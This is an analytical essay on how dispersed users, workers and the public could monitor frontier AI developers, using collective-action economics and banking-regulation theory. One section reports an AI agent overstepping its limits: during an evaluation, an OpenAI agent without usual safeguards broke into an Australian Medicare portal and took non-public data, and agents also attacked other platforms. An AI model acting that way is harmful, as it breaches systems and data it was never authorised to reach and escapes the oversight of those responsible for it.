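# Representing users, workers and the public in the oversight of AI developers

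## Who the stakeholders are and who may check AI developers today

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on the few with yearly revenue above $500 million.

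AI developers' decisions about testing, release, data and accidents affect users, workers and the general public, who have no part in making them. These people are dispersed stakeholders, meaning that they are very numerous, have no common organisation, and each have only a little at stake in most decisions. Few of them watch the companies because the effort would outweigh what one person could expect to gain, a pattern economists call rational apathy. One possible remedy is a representative body, an organisation that a group authorises to act for it and that answers to the group in some way. Shareholders, directors and governments already watch the companies to some extent, so the case for a new body depends on what they leave undone.

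### Users, workers and the public

More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, and more than 100 million customers pay for it, according to figures OpenAI gave at a press briefing. Bloomberg covered the briefing on 2 December 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Three years earlier, the weekly count was 100 million. About one user in twelve pays, though this ratio is rough because the paying figure combines consumer subscriptions with business seats. Most users therefore have no payment to withhold if they dislike what the company does.

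Google reported a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in its summary for August 2026, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in the autumn of 2025. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, an article by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives both numbers but warns that monthly counts are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Adding the three counts would not give a reliable total either, because the same person may use all three products.

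Workers have different relationships with AI developers. By far the largest group is people whose jobs AI changes. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that about one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, meaning that the technology could take over some of its tasks. Most of these people have no dealings with a developer; their employer buys the system. The developers' own employees number only in the thousands at each company, but they can see things that no outsider can. A third group, contracted data workers, write, label and rate the examples from which models learn, often for an outsourcing firm with no public link to the developer. Counts of these data workers are poor. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, which includes data labelling.

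The public includes users and workers as well as everyone else. A nurse in Brisbane may be a citizen who uses ChatGPT at home and an AI scheduling tool on the ward. The designers of a body with separate seats for users, workers and citizens would have to decide whether to represent her in one group or all three. Her neighbour may never have used a chatbot but still bear some of the risk, because an AI system can damage a service he depends on even if he never agreed to the system's terms of use.

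### Monitoring, and the Medicare breach of June 2026

To monitor a company is to find out what it does, judge it, and bring about a consequence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly. Somebody must be able to notice that something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, and halt and undo what the system is doing. That person must also stand to suffer for not acting. A break-in at an Australian government website gives some idea of how far various people currently get with each step.

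As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI set an agent to research public medical spending. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This one ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

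| Who learned of the breach | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | by 12 August | 54 |
| Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 11 September | 84 |
| The office of the responsible minister | 17 September | 90 |
| The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 19 September | 92 |
| The public | 24 September (23 September in New York) | 97 |

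Nobody outside OpenAI discovered the breach on their own. The government's systems missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI found it only because its staff reviewed what the company described as billions of past agent runs, after its agents had attacked other platforms in July. It then took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

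Notice came on 10 September in an email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but nobody formally told the government then.

For some days, public officials as well as OpenAI held back information about the breach. On 18 September the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek an agreement under which OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. These messages became public on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

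Opinions differed on how serious the incident was. Services Australia first rated the impact "low", and its staff went through server logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had admitted. Marles thought the breach was relatively minor but unacceptable. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". The agency could check OpenAI's account against its own logs, but a patient who read all three opinions in the newspaper had no such way to choose among them.

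OpenAI has faced few consequences so far. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament in early October, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics. The page also states that the agent broke no current law, which is more than the evidence supports, because no prosecutor or court examined the question. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but he explained why a charge would be hard to prove. An AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have criminal intent, and a prosecutor would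 have to attribute intent or knowledge to the company for acts it neither directed nor foresaw.

OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach either. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian Parliament in October that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law to change this. On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. His government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so the main consequence of this breach will probably fall on whichever company has the next breach.

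A Medicare patient could do nothing about the breach for the 97 days before she heard of it. Afterwards she could write to her member of parliament, complain to the agency, or close her ChatGPT account if she had one, but she could hardly leave a universal insurance scheme. To claim damages, she would have needed to suffer some harm herself, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, which also makes this a mild case. If the agent had copied those records, OpenAI would have known for about six weeks before patients had any reason to watch for fraud or blackmail.

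### Who can vote, sue or demand information

Company law gives nearly all formal power over a corporation to its owners, the shareholders. Hayden and Bodie (2025) explain in *A Democratic Participation Model for Corporate Governance* that only shareholders elect the directors, who have the final authority inside the company. Only shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which an owner sues on the company's behalf, typically because the directors have breached their duties to it. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose may also inspect certain books and records.

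Directors have wide access to the company's files, so they can find out far more than shareholders can. They can also replace its chief executive. The board is the body most likely to have both the information and the authority to stop a model's release, but investors choose its members.

Thirty American states, not including Delaware, have tried to soften this arrangement with constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider how a decision affects employees, customers and others. Hayden and Bodie point out that these laws do not penalize directors who ignore these groups, and give the groups no way to hold directors to account. They propose extending votes beyond shareholders, but only to groups that have a strong interest in the company, and only if an accurate, manageable marker shows who has that interest. A payroll identifies an AI developer's employees fairly well. A user account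 is a weaker marker, since one person can open several, and it is hard to think of any marker for the public.

The powers of external regulators vary by country. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, fine them, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. California's act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Its definition of such an incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed aggregate health statistics would probably not count. Australia had no equivalent when the Medicare breach occurred.

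Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This understates the Commission's formal powers, but it is accurate for users, workers and ordinary citizens. They can sue over harm they have suffered themselves, for instance under contract or consumer law, but not simply because they think a board has run the company badly.

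### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. On its face, this duty goes well beyond a constituency statute, which only permits directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders.

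Other sections of the statute undo much of that. Under Section 365, directors do not owe a duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The section also protects a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected by its conduct. The company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

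Under Section 367, shareholders may sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Walsh described OpenAI as a trillion-dollar company. At that value, 2% is $20 billion, a stake that very few investors could hold. After a stock market listing, $2 million would be enough, which is about 0.0002% of the company. A pension fund could easily meet that minimum, and so could 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each, if somebody brought them together.

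Either way, the plaintiff has to be an owner. A Medicare patient is arguably among the people materially affected by OpenAI's conduct, so the directors had to consider her interests, but if they failed to, she had no legal standing to sue. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the state attorneys general also have some authority over the two companies on the public's behalf.

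### What makes someone a representative

A director who conscientiously weighs patients' interests is still not their representative. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two common accounts of what is missing. One is authorisation, meaning that people have given the representative the right to act for them, for instance by electing her. The other is accountability, meaning that she must answer to them for what she has done. Pitkin regarded both as merely formal, because they cover how the relationship begins and ends but not what a representative should do in between. In her view, representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that is responsive to them.

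Both formal conditions are still useful for testing who could monitor a company on behalf of the groups it affects. OpenAI's directors meet neither condition for Medicare patients. Walsh spoke up for the public, but nobody had chosen him to do so or could dismiss him for doing it badly. An Australian minister meets both conditions, though weakly, because voters choose a government on many issues and can hardly remove one over a statistics portal. Accountability also requires the possibility of consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which requires a person to explain herself but need not lead to any consequences.

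Representatives can also be given more or less freedom. A delegate follows the instructions of the people she represents. A trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them, as Edmund Burke promised the voters of Bristol in 1774. Pitkin thought that neither extreme was representation. Someone who only relays orders is a tool, and someone who persistently acts against her constituents' wishes owes them a good explanation.

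Representatives who monitor a company tend to act as trustees, using their own judgement, because people cannot give instructions about an event they have not heard about. People could give standing instructions, such as a rule that a company must disclose every breach within a fixed number of days, but much would still be left to the representative's judgement. The Services Australia official who wanted no announcement without mutual consent was using that sort of discretion. He may have had good reasons, since his colleagues were still going through the logs, but patients had no opportunity to ask him for them.

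## Theory: why people with small stakes do not monitor

Economists have two explanations for why large groups neglect their common interests, and writers on company law often treat the two as one. The first is rational apathy, in which a person does not act because acting is not worth her while. The second is free-riding, in which acting would be worth her while, but she waits in the hope that somebody else will do it. The remedies differ, because an apathetic person needs an easier way to act or more to gain by acting, while free-riders need a way to agree on who will act.

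### Rational apathy

In the standard model, a person acts only if p × b > c, where b is what she gains if a decision goes her way, p is the chance that her own action brings this about, and c is the cost of acting, including her time.

Suppose that an AI developer plans to protect stored conversations less carefully, and that this will cost its 1.2 billion users an average of $10 each through fraud and nuisance. One user could spend three hours reading the company's documents and send a well-argued objection, which has one chance in ten million of changing the company's mind. Her expected gain is $10 divided by ten million, or a millionth of a dollar. If she values her time at $15 an hour, her cost is $45, so it is reasonable for her not to object. The other users make the same choice, and together they lose $12 billion.

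More influence would not be enough to change her mind, because even if her objection were certain to succeed, she would be spending $45 worth of time to save $10. For the users as a whole, though, her three hours would be worth spending, because one chance in ten million of saving $12 billion is worth $1,200. It would still be wasteful for all of them to read the documents, since that would take $54 billion worth of time. They would do best if a few people read on everyone's behalf and the rest shared the cost, which economists call delegated monitoring. A budget of $12 million would cost each user one cent.

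The economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study the parties' programmes and, if voting is at all inconvenient, little reason to vote. Downs also expected people to know more about policies that affect their earnings than about those that affect what they buy, because most people earn their income in one trade and spend it on hundreds of things. An AI developer's managers think about one company all year, whereas a user who spent three hours a year on each of a hundred companies whose decisions affect her would need seven and a half working weeks.

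Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had noticed the same passivity among shareholders in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They considered it blameworthy but inevitable once ownership had separated from control, according to a scholar quoted by the Shareholder Forum (2024). Law-and-economics scholars later stopped blaming shareholders and called their passivity rational apathy. Fairfax (2019), in *From Apathy to Activism*, cites Robert Clark's textbook *Corporate Law* (1986), among other works, for the idea. She adds that many lawyers and directors thought apathy desirable as well as rational, because directors knew the business better than scattered owners did. That defence is harder to make for users and the public, because directors have much less reason to serve their interests.

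Shareholder voting is the best place to test the model, because brokers' records show how much each person had at stake and whether they voted. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, obtained anonymous records for 46 million accounts of American retail investors (people who invest their own money), covering 17,937 company meetings between 2015 and 2017. At the average meeting, 11% of accounts voted, and these held 32% of the shares owned by retail investors. Only 3% voted among the fifth of accounts with the smallest portfolios, worth $588 on average, compared with 15% among the fifth with the largest, worth almost $650,000 on average.

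The other patterns also fit the model. Investors voted more often when a company was performing badly or had called a special meeting, both signs that more was at stake, and less often when they could not use their preferred way of voting. Even among the largest portfolios, about 85% of accounts did not vote, although the company sends shareholders the papers and voting takes a few minutes, much less work than checking an AI developer's conduct.

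Apathy can also be hard to see when somebody else acts by default. Kastiel and Nili (2016), in *In Search of the "Absent" Shareholders*, found that the proportion of shares in large American companies that went unvoted rose from 15.2% in 2008 to 21.7% in 2015. Until 2010, brokers could vote in uncontested director elections for clients who had sent no instructions. After the New York Stock Exchange stopped this, the unvoted proportion in those elections jumped from 14% to 24%. It stayed at about 13.5% on the appointment of auditors, where brokers kept the right to vote. Shareholders had probably not become more apathetic, since the earlier turnout figures included votes that brokers had cast for them.

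### Free-riding and the volunteer's dilemma

The average loss in the invented case is $10, but some losses could be much larger. A hospital group that stores patients' details in the system might lose $100,000, enough to make a security check worth paying for. But if other hospital groups use the same system, each would prefer one of the others to pay for the check.

This is central to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Once anyone provides a public good, everyone in the group benefits, including members who contributed nothing. Olson concluded that large groups would provide too little of such goods, or none. The exception was what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member would gain enough from the good to be willing to pay its whole cost alone. Where members differ in size, he expected the largest to bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

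If several members could each afford to pay, the outcome is less clear. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), which gave the game its name. Suppose that N hospital groups rent the same AI system. Each group will lose b = $100,000 unless at least one of them pays for a security check, which costs c = $20,000, and shares the result.

A group that pays always ends up b − c = $80,000 better off than if nobody had paid. A group that waits gets the full b = $100,000, unless all the others wait too. Let q be the probability that any one group waits. The chance that the other N − 1 groups all wait is q^(N−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

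In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every group chooses at random with the same probabilities, and none could do better by changing its own. This requires paying and waiting to be equally attractive:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

Solving for q gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N groups wait, leaving the check undone, is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Number of hospital groups | Chance that a given group pays | Average number that pay | Chance that nobody pays |
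|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.6 | just under 20% |

Adding more groups does not make the check more likely, because each group becomes less willing to pay. A group is indifferent between paying and waiting only when the chance that none of the others will pay is c/b, here 20%. Its own small chance of paying brings the risk that nobody pays slightly below 20%. Sometimes two or three groups pay for the same check, and sometimes nobody does. On average each group is $80,000 better off, the same as if it had paid for the check itself. If ten groups agreed to split one bill, each would be $98,000 better off.

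There are also equilibria without randomness, in which one particular group pays for the monitoring and the others rely on it. Diekmann (1993) notes that these usually require coordination. Ten hospital groups with a trade association could probably coordinate, but it would be much harder for a thousand firms that do not know who else uses the system.

Experiments support only part of the theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises evidence that, in laboratory versions of the game, each person volunteers less often as the group grows, but the task typically gets done at least as often. So free-riding among people who have enough to gain may be a smaller obstacle than the equation suggests. However, laboratory players know the cost, the benefit and the number of other players, while a hospital group may not know that there is anything to check.

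A larger potential loss also makes it more likely that someone will pay. If each hospital group stood to lose $1 million, c/b would be 0.02 and the chance that nobody paid would never exceed 2%. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, a theoretical paper on how cooperation survives, suggests encouraging people to volunteer by increasing the damage from failure. This works only if the potential volunteers know about the damage, so a large risk that a developer keeps to itself does not motivate anyone outside.

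Free-riding can also weaken the threat of a takeover as a remedy for bad management. An outsider could profit by buying a badly run company cheaply and improving it, but Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that small shareholders have a reason not to sell. Suppose that a share is worth $10 under the present managers and would be worth $15 under the buyer, who offers $12. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed, and knows that her few shares will not decide it, does better to keep them and wait for $15. If all shareholders reason like this, the buyer has to offer $15, which leaves nothing to pay for finding the badly run company. *Activism and Takeovers* points out that shareholders can also free-ride on an activist who stays a minority owner, because they share in any improvement she brings about.

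Free-riding also affects whose views are represented. Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu (2025), in *Freeriders and Underdogs*, studied 65,022 proposals put to shareholders of American companies and 98,242 elsewhere. Insiders and investment funds vote almost regardless of whether their votes will matter. Among all other shareholders, participation was 24% in the United States and 5% abroad. If the regular voters favour a proposal, small shareholders who agree with it can skip the vote and still expect to win, while those who disagree have a stronger reason to vote. By the study's estimates, the results on 14% of American proposals and 11% of foreign ones went against what a majority would have chosen if everyone had voted.

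Making it easier to vote can make this worse, because the dissatisfied minority responds first and the majority's supporters turn out only once voting is easier still. These figures depend heavily on the model, because nobody polled the shareholders about what they wanted. But they are a reason to be cautious about AI developers letting users vote on their policies, as Facebook once did. If contented users assume that the company's plan will pass anyway, most votes will come from people who dislike it.

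### Secrecy, technical difficulty and the option of leaving

In the invented case, three hours of reading was enough to find the problem, but with a real AI developer, reading often would not be enough. Before the announcement, a Medicare patient had practically no way to find out about the breach in July 2026, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own records and the agency's server logs.

Disclosure reduces this effort, but a person still has to understand what the company has disclosed. The reports that developers publish with new models can run to more than a hundred pages, and much of the content is test results that mean little to a reader who does not know how hard the tests are or what the company left out. She would also have to start again with each new model. A chatbot could summarise the report in a minute, but the summary would not include what the developer had withheld, and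 she might well be relying on that developer's product to judge the developer.

Secrecy and difficulty also reduce p. An outsider has to find the problem, judge it correctly and bring about a consequence. If she had a one-in-ten chance at each step, her overall chance would be one in a thousand. A law that forced companies to announce every incident would guarantee the first step, but her overall chance would still be only one in a hundred.

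A dissatisfied customer can leave instead of complaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, an attempt to change the organisation from within. Customers can leave without organising and with very little knowledge, and if enough of them go, the company has to respond. But users who pay nothing take no subscription revenue with them. They may also find that the rival product has the same fault, or have no way of telling whether it does.

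Exit does not protect people who never used the product, and an employee whose firm has bought an AI system can escape it only by changing jobs. Even a user who closes her account remains exposed to what the company's AI agents do online. Customers can also be satisfied with a product that puts other people at risk.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite strong competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to road transport. Similarly, Brav and colleagues found that small investors who had voted against a company's management were more likely to sell their shares afterwards. If the users who worry most about safety are the first to leave an AI developer, its remaining users will be less demanding.

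The comparison between shareholders and the people affected by AI has limits. Shareholders have legal rights that users and patients lack, and they can sell at the market price. A shareholder can also buy more shares, which increases both her influence and her reward for using it. Fairfax attributes shareholders' shift from apathy to activism partly to hedge funds and the growing dominance of institutional investors, whose stakes are large enough to justify the effort. A user cannot buy a larger stake in her own safety, and a patient cannot collect other patients' claims and profit from enforcing them. However, someone who fears for her job or her medical records may care more than the owner of $588 worth of shares. The theory predicts that she will do nothing only if she has little chance of changing anything, or if acting would still take too much time or money.

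### Groups that organise anyway

Some large groups do organise. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects examples among people who share a resource that overuse could ruin. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for the fishing sites each September and then moved along by one site each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They did not have to hire an inspector, because a fisher who took another's good site would meet its rightful user there that morning. On the irrigation systems Ostrom studied, the farmer next in line for water had good reason to check that the one before him stopped on time.

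Ostrom's cases show that monitoring can take little effort when people do it as part of their ordinary work. Her lasting institutions also had clear membership, rules that the members could change, penalties that began small, and monitors who answered to the members or were members themselves. The groups she chose to study ranged from 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, who do not know one another and cannot see what happens inside OpenAI. Those users would also have to restrain a company outside their group, whereas the fishers had to restrain one another. An AI developer's employees come much closer to Ostrom's conditions, since they see part of the work every day and depend on the company for their living.

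Olson argued that large organisations survive by offering selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive. The American Medical Association lobbied for all doctors, but it attracted members partly with its journal and with help against malpractice suits. Many trade unions relied on agreements that made membership a condition of the job. Olson saw the lobbying as a by-product of organisations that people had joined for other reasons.

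An association of AI users could try the same by selling product tests, legal insurance or help with recovering a hacked account. It would need a service worth paying for and a way to exclude people who don't pay. It would also have to spend part of the income on monitoring AI developers. Members would not have joined for the monitoring and might never check that it was done. The association would then have its own problem of rational apathy, because members would be too busy to watch its officers.

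One person may also take on the monitoring because of what she gains from it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. When millions of people benefit and a few companies bear the costs, the companies have far more reason to organise, so such laws should hardly ever pass. Wilson argued that some pass because of a political entrepreneur, who speaks for the unorganised majority and receives attention, office or a place in history in return. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in 1966, and Congress passed a federal safety law later that year.

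An entrepreneur needs a story that the public can follow and a legislature or court that can act on it. Senator Fatima Payman's request for the officials' messages about the Medicare breach is a modest example, and it came after OpenAI had told the government. A scandal may get a law passed, but enforcing the law takes years of dull work, during which the companies still have their lawyers and the entrepreneur may move on to another cause. An AI developer can also spend company money on answering its critics. Management has the same advantage in American contests for shareholders' votes, where it may typically use company funds to gather support, while its challengers may do so only if they win, as FindLaw explains.

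Some people act because they think it right. Downs's model does not easily explain why many millions of people vote in elections when almost none of them could expect to decide the result. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook responded in 1968 by adding a term, D, for the satisfaction of taking part, so that a person votes if p × b − c + D > 0. Brav and colleagues found signs of D among shareholders. Some voted though their holdings were far too small to matter, and turnout was higher among those who lived in counties with high turnout in political elections. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro objected in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) that such additions rescue the theory after the fact, since D can explain any turnout. The objection is fair unless D is measured separately, and county turnout is only a rough measure of it.

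Conviction can also enter through b, if a person cares about what others lose. The user in the invented case had one chance in ten million of saving everyone $12 billion, an expected benefit of $1,200. If she valued a stranger's dollar at four cents of her own, the three hours would be worth her while, whereas her own expected gain was only a millionth of a dollar. But this result depends on p. If her chance were one in a billion, the expected benefit to everyone would be $12, and the three hours would not be worthwhile even if she valued a stranger's dollar as much as her own.

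Altruists can free-ride too. Someone who wants the documents read, and does not mind who reads them, has no reason to read them herself if she expects another volunteer to. A person who acts for the satisfaction of taking part may stop once she has it, and signing a petition can provide it in a minute. Checking a developer's safety claims takes months of work, most of which will turn up nothing. People with strong convictions are therefore more useful as monitors when somebody pays them a salary and gives them access to the evidence.

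The internet could make several of these remedies easier. *Wireless Investors Apathy Obsolescence* (2023) argues that small shareholders who meet online can build enough trust to overcome their collective action problems. One member can read the company's filings and tell thousands of others what is in them, which lowers c for everyone else. This works only if the reader is competent and honest, and the other members can tell that she is. It also depends on filings, which public companies have to publish. An online group of AI users could discuss only what a developer chose or was obliged to reveal.

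Kastiel and Nili propose a way for individual investors to vote with less effort. When an investor logs in to her brokerage account, a window would offer her a few standing choices, such as always voting with a particular large fund or following a professional adviser's recommendations. She would decide once whom to trust, instead of studying dozens of proposals a year. This works only because funds and advisers already study the proposals. AI users could rely on someone else's judgement in this way only if there were someone well informed who had access to the developer and no reason to flatter it.

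An intermediary who is given the job of monitoring won't necessarily care about doing it well, either. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes the institutions that now cast most shareholder votes in the United States. Regulators generally require them to vote, but they often have little financial incentive to vote thoughtfully, because the gains go mainly to the people whose money they manage. They follow the procedure very carefully but are largely indifferent to the result.

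## Theory and proposals: handing the monitoring to a representative

A group that hires one monitor saves its members a lot of work, but it must then make sure the monitor does the job. The economist Douglas Diamond included both effects in one calculation in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), a paper on why banks exist.

### One monitor instead of many

Suppose N people have lent money to a company. Monitoring would cost each of them K, and good monitoring would be worth S to the whole group. If everyone monitors separately, they spend N × K. If they appoint one monitor, they spend K plus D, the cost of keeping the monitor honest. Delegation makes sense if K + D is less than both S and N × K.

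*Banks as Information Producers*, a set of lecture notes, contains an example that Diamond published in 1996. A firm borrows $1 million from 10,000 investors, $100 from each. Its project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million, but only the firm can see which has happened. Finding out would cost each investor $200, so if they all did it, they would spend $2 million monitoring a $1 million loan.

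If nobody monitors the firm, it can always blame bad luck for paying investors less than it promised. The investors' only defence is to close it down whenever it underpays. Closure destroys everything the firm has left, which means losing $1 million one time in five, or $200,000 on average. Investors who want to earn 5% must then charge 31.25% interest. A monitor who could confirm that the firm had been unlucky would prevent this loss for $200, and the interest rate could fall to about 6.25%.

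However, the investors cannot see what the monitor sees. A bank that collected the loan for them could claim that the firm repaid very little and keep the difference. In Diamond's solution, the bank promises its depositors a fixed amount and loses its business if it pays less. The depositors then have to check only whether they received the promised amount.

This achieves nothing with a single loan, because the bank fails whenever the firm does, which is one time in five. A bank with two unrelated loans can charge enough interest to survive one bad result, so it fails only if both go wrong, a 4% chance. With hundreds of unrelated loans, failure becomes very unlikely and D almost disappears.

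The saving would be even larger for AI users. A body with $60 million a year could employ 150 people at $400,000 each, including their equipment and travel, and would cost ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users five cents each. In the invented case of the poorly protected conversations, users stood to lose $12 billion in total. The body would pay for itself if it raised the chance of preventing such a loss by half a percentage point. Collecting five cents from each user would cost more than it raised, but a levy on the developers could fund the body instead.

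D is much harder to reduce. A depositor can tell that her bank has let her down when it pays her less than it promised, but a user whose monitoring body reports no problems cannot tell whether the developer behaved well, the developer misled the body, or the body did no monitoring. Spreading the body's work over many companies would not help much either, because there are only a few frontier AI developers and they use similar methods. A body that misses a fault at one may well miss it at the others.

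### Why depositors need a representative

In Diamond's model, depositors can rely on the bank's promise because the bank so rarely fails. Real banks make loans that can go bad together, and they sometimes gamble with depositors' money, so someone has to monitor the bank too. *The Prudential Regulation of Banks* (1994), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, examines who that should be. Under their representation hypothesis, bank regulation exists because small depositors need someone to monitor the bank for them.

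An ordinary large company borrows from a few banks and investment funds. These lenders read its accounts, attach conditions to their loans and can take charge if the company breaks those conditions. A bank borrows from hundreds of thousands of depositors, most of whom have little money in it and could not judge its loans. Deposit insurance removes what little reason they have to monitor the bank, but even without it most would have too little at stake to do so. They could still withdraw their money in a panic, but a panic can ruin a sound bank as well as a bad one.

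The representative should not run the bank all the time. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the bank repays its depositors, so they gain from a big success and can lose no more than they put in. Depositors are owed a fixed sum, so they gain nothing extra from a big success and lose only if the bank does very badly. Shareholders therefore favour risk and depositors favour caution, and the state of the bank determines which of them makes the better decision.

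Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. In good times its assets are worth $130 million, and it can keep them safe or make a risky investment that leaves it with $150 million nine times in ten and $80 million otherwise. In bad times its assets are worth only $92 million, and the risky investment is equally likely to leave it with $110 million or $60 million.

| State of the bank | Choice | Shareholders' average | Depositors' average | Total |
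|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Safe | $40 million | $90 million | $130 million |
| Healthy | Risky | $54 million | $89 million | $143 million |
| Weak | Safe | $2 million | $90 million | $92 million |
| Weak | Risky | $10 million | $75 million | $85 million |

In the healthy bank, depositors would turn down an investment worth $13 million on average to protect $1 million of their own. In the weak bank, shareholders would accept an investment that loses $7 million on average, because the depositors would bear most of the loss. Control should therefore stay with the shareholders while the bank is healthy and pass to the depositors' representative once losses have used up most of the owners' capital. This also gives managers a reason to avoid losses, because they do not want an outsider telling them to sell assets and cut back.

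Regulators decide when to step in by looking at a bank's capital ratio, roughly the owners' money as a share of the bank's assets. A bank that falls below the minimum has to raise new capital or accept restrictions.

The representative also needs a reason to act. Officials are blamed at once for closing a weak bank, and if they wait, they may have left the job before it fails. Dewatripont and Tirole wanted the representative to have the interests of an ordinary creditor. An insurance fund that has to repay depositors out of its own money comes close to this, if politicians cannot pressure it to be lenient. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

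### Where the comparison with AI fails

Depositors all have the same kind of claim, measured in money. Whether they have $500 or $5,000 in the bank, they want it back, so their representative knows what to ask for and they can see whether she got it. Users of an AI system share no such claim. One may want it to answer medical questions frankly, another may want it to refuse more of them, and a translator may hope that the next model is never released.

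Users also gain when a model improves, which makes them partly like shareholders. People who never use AI are more like depositors, because they bear some of the risk and may see little of the benefit. A representative of both groups would have to decide how much caution to ask for without guidance from a contract.

AI also has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio to show when an outsider should step in. A developer's accounts can't serve this purpose, because its profits can rise while its control over its models gets worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing, for each new generation of models, how long the developer took to build it and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. The developer would also announce in advance which findings it must resolve before it takes the next step.

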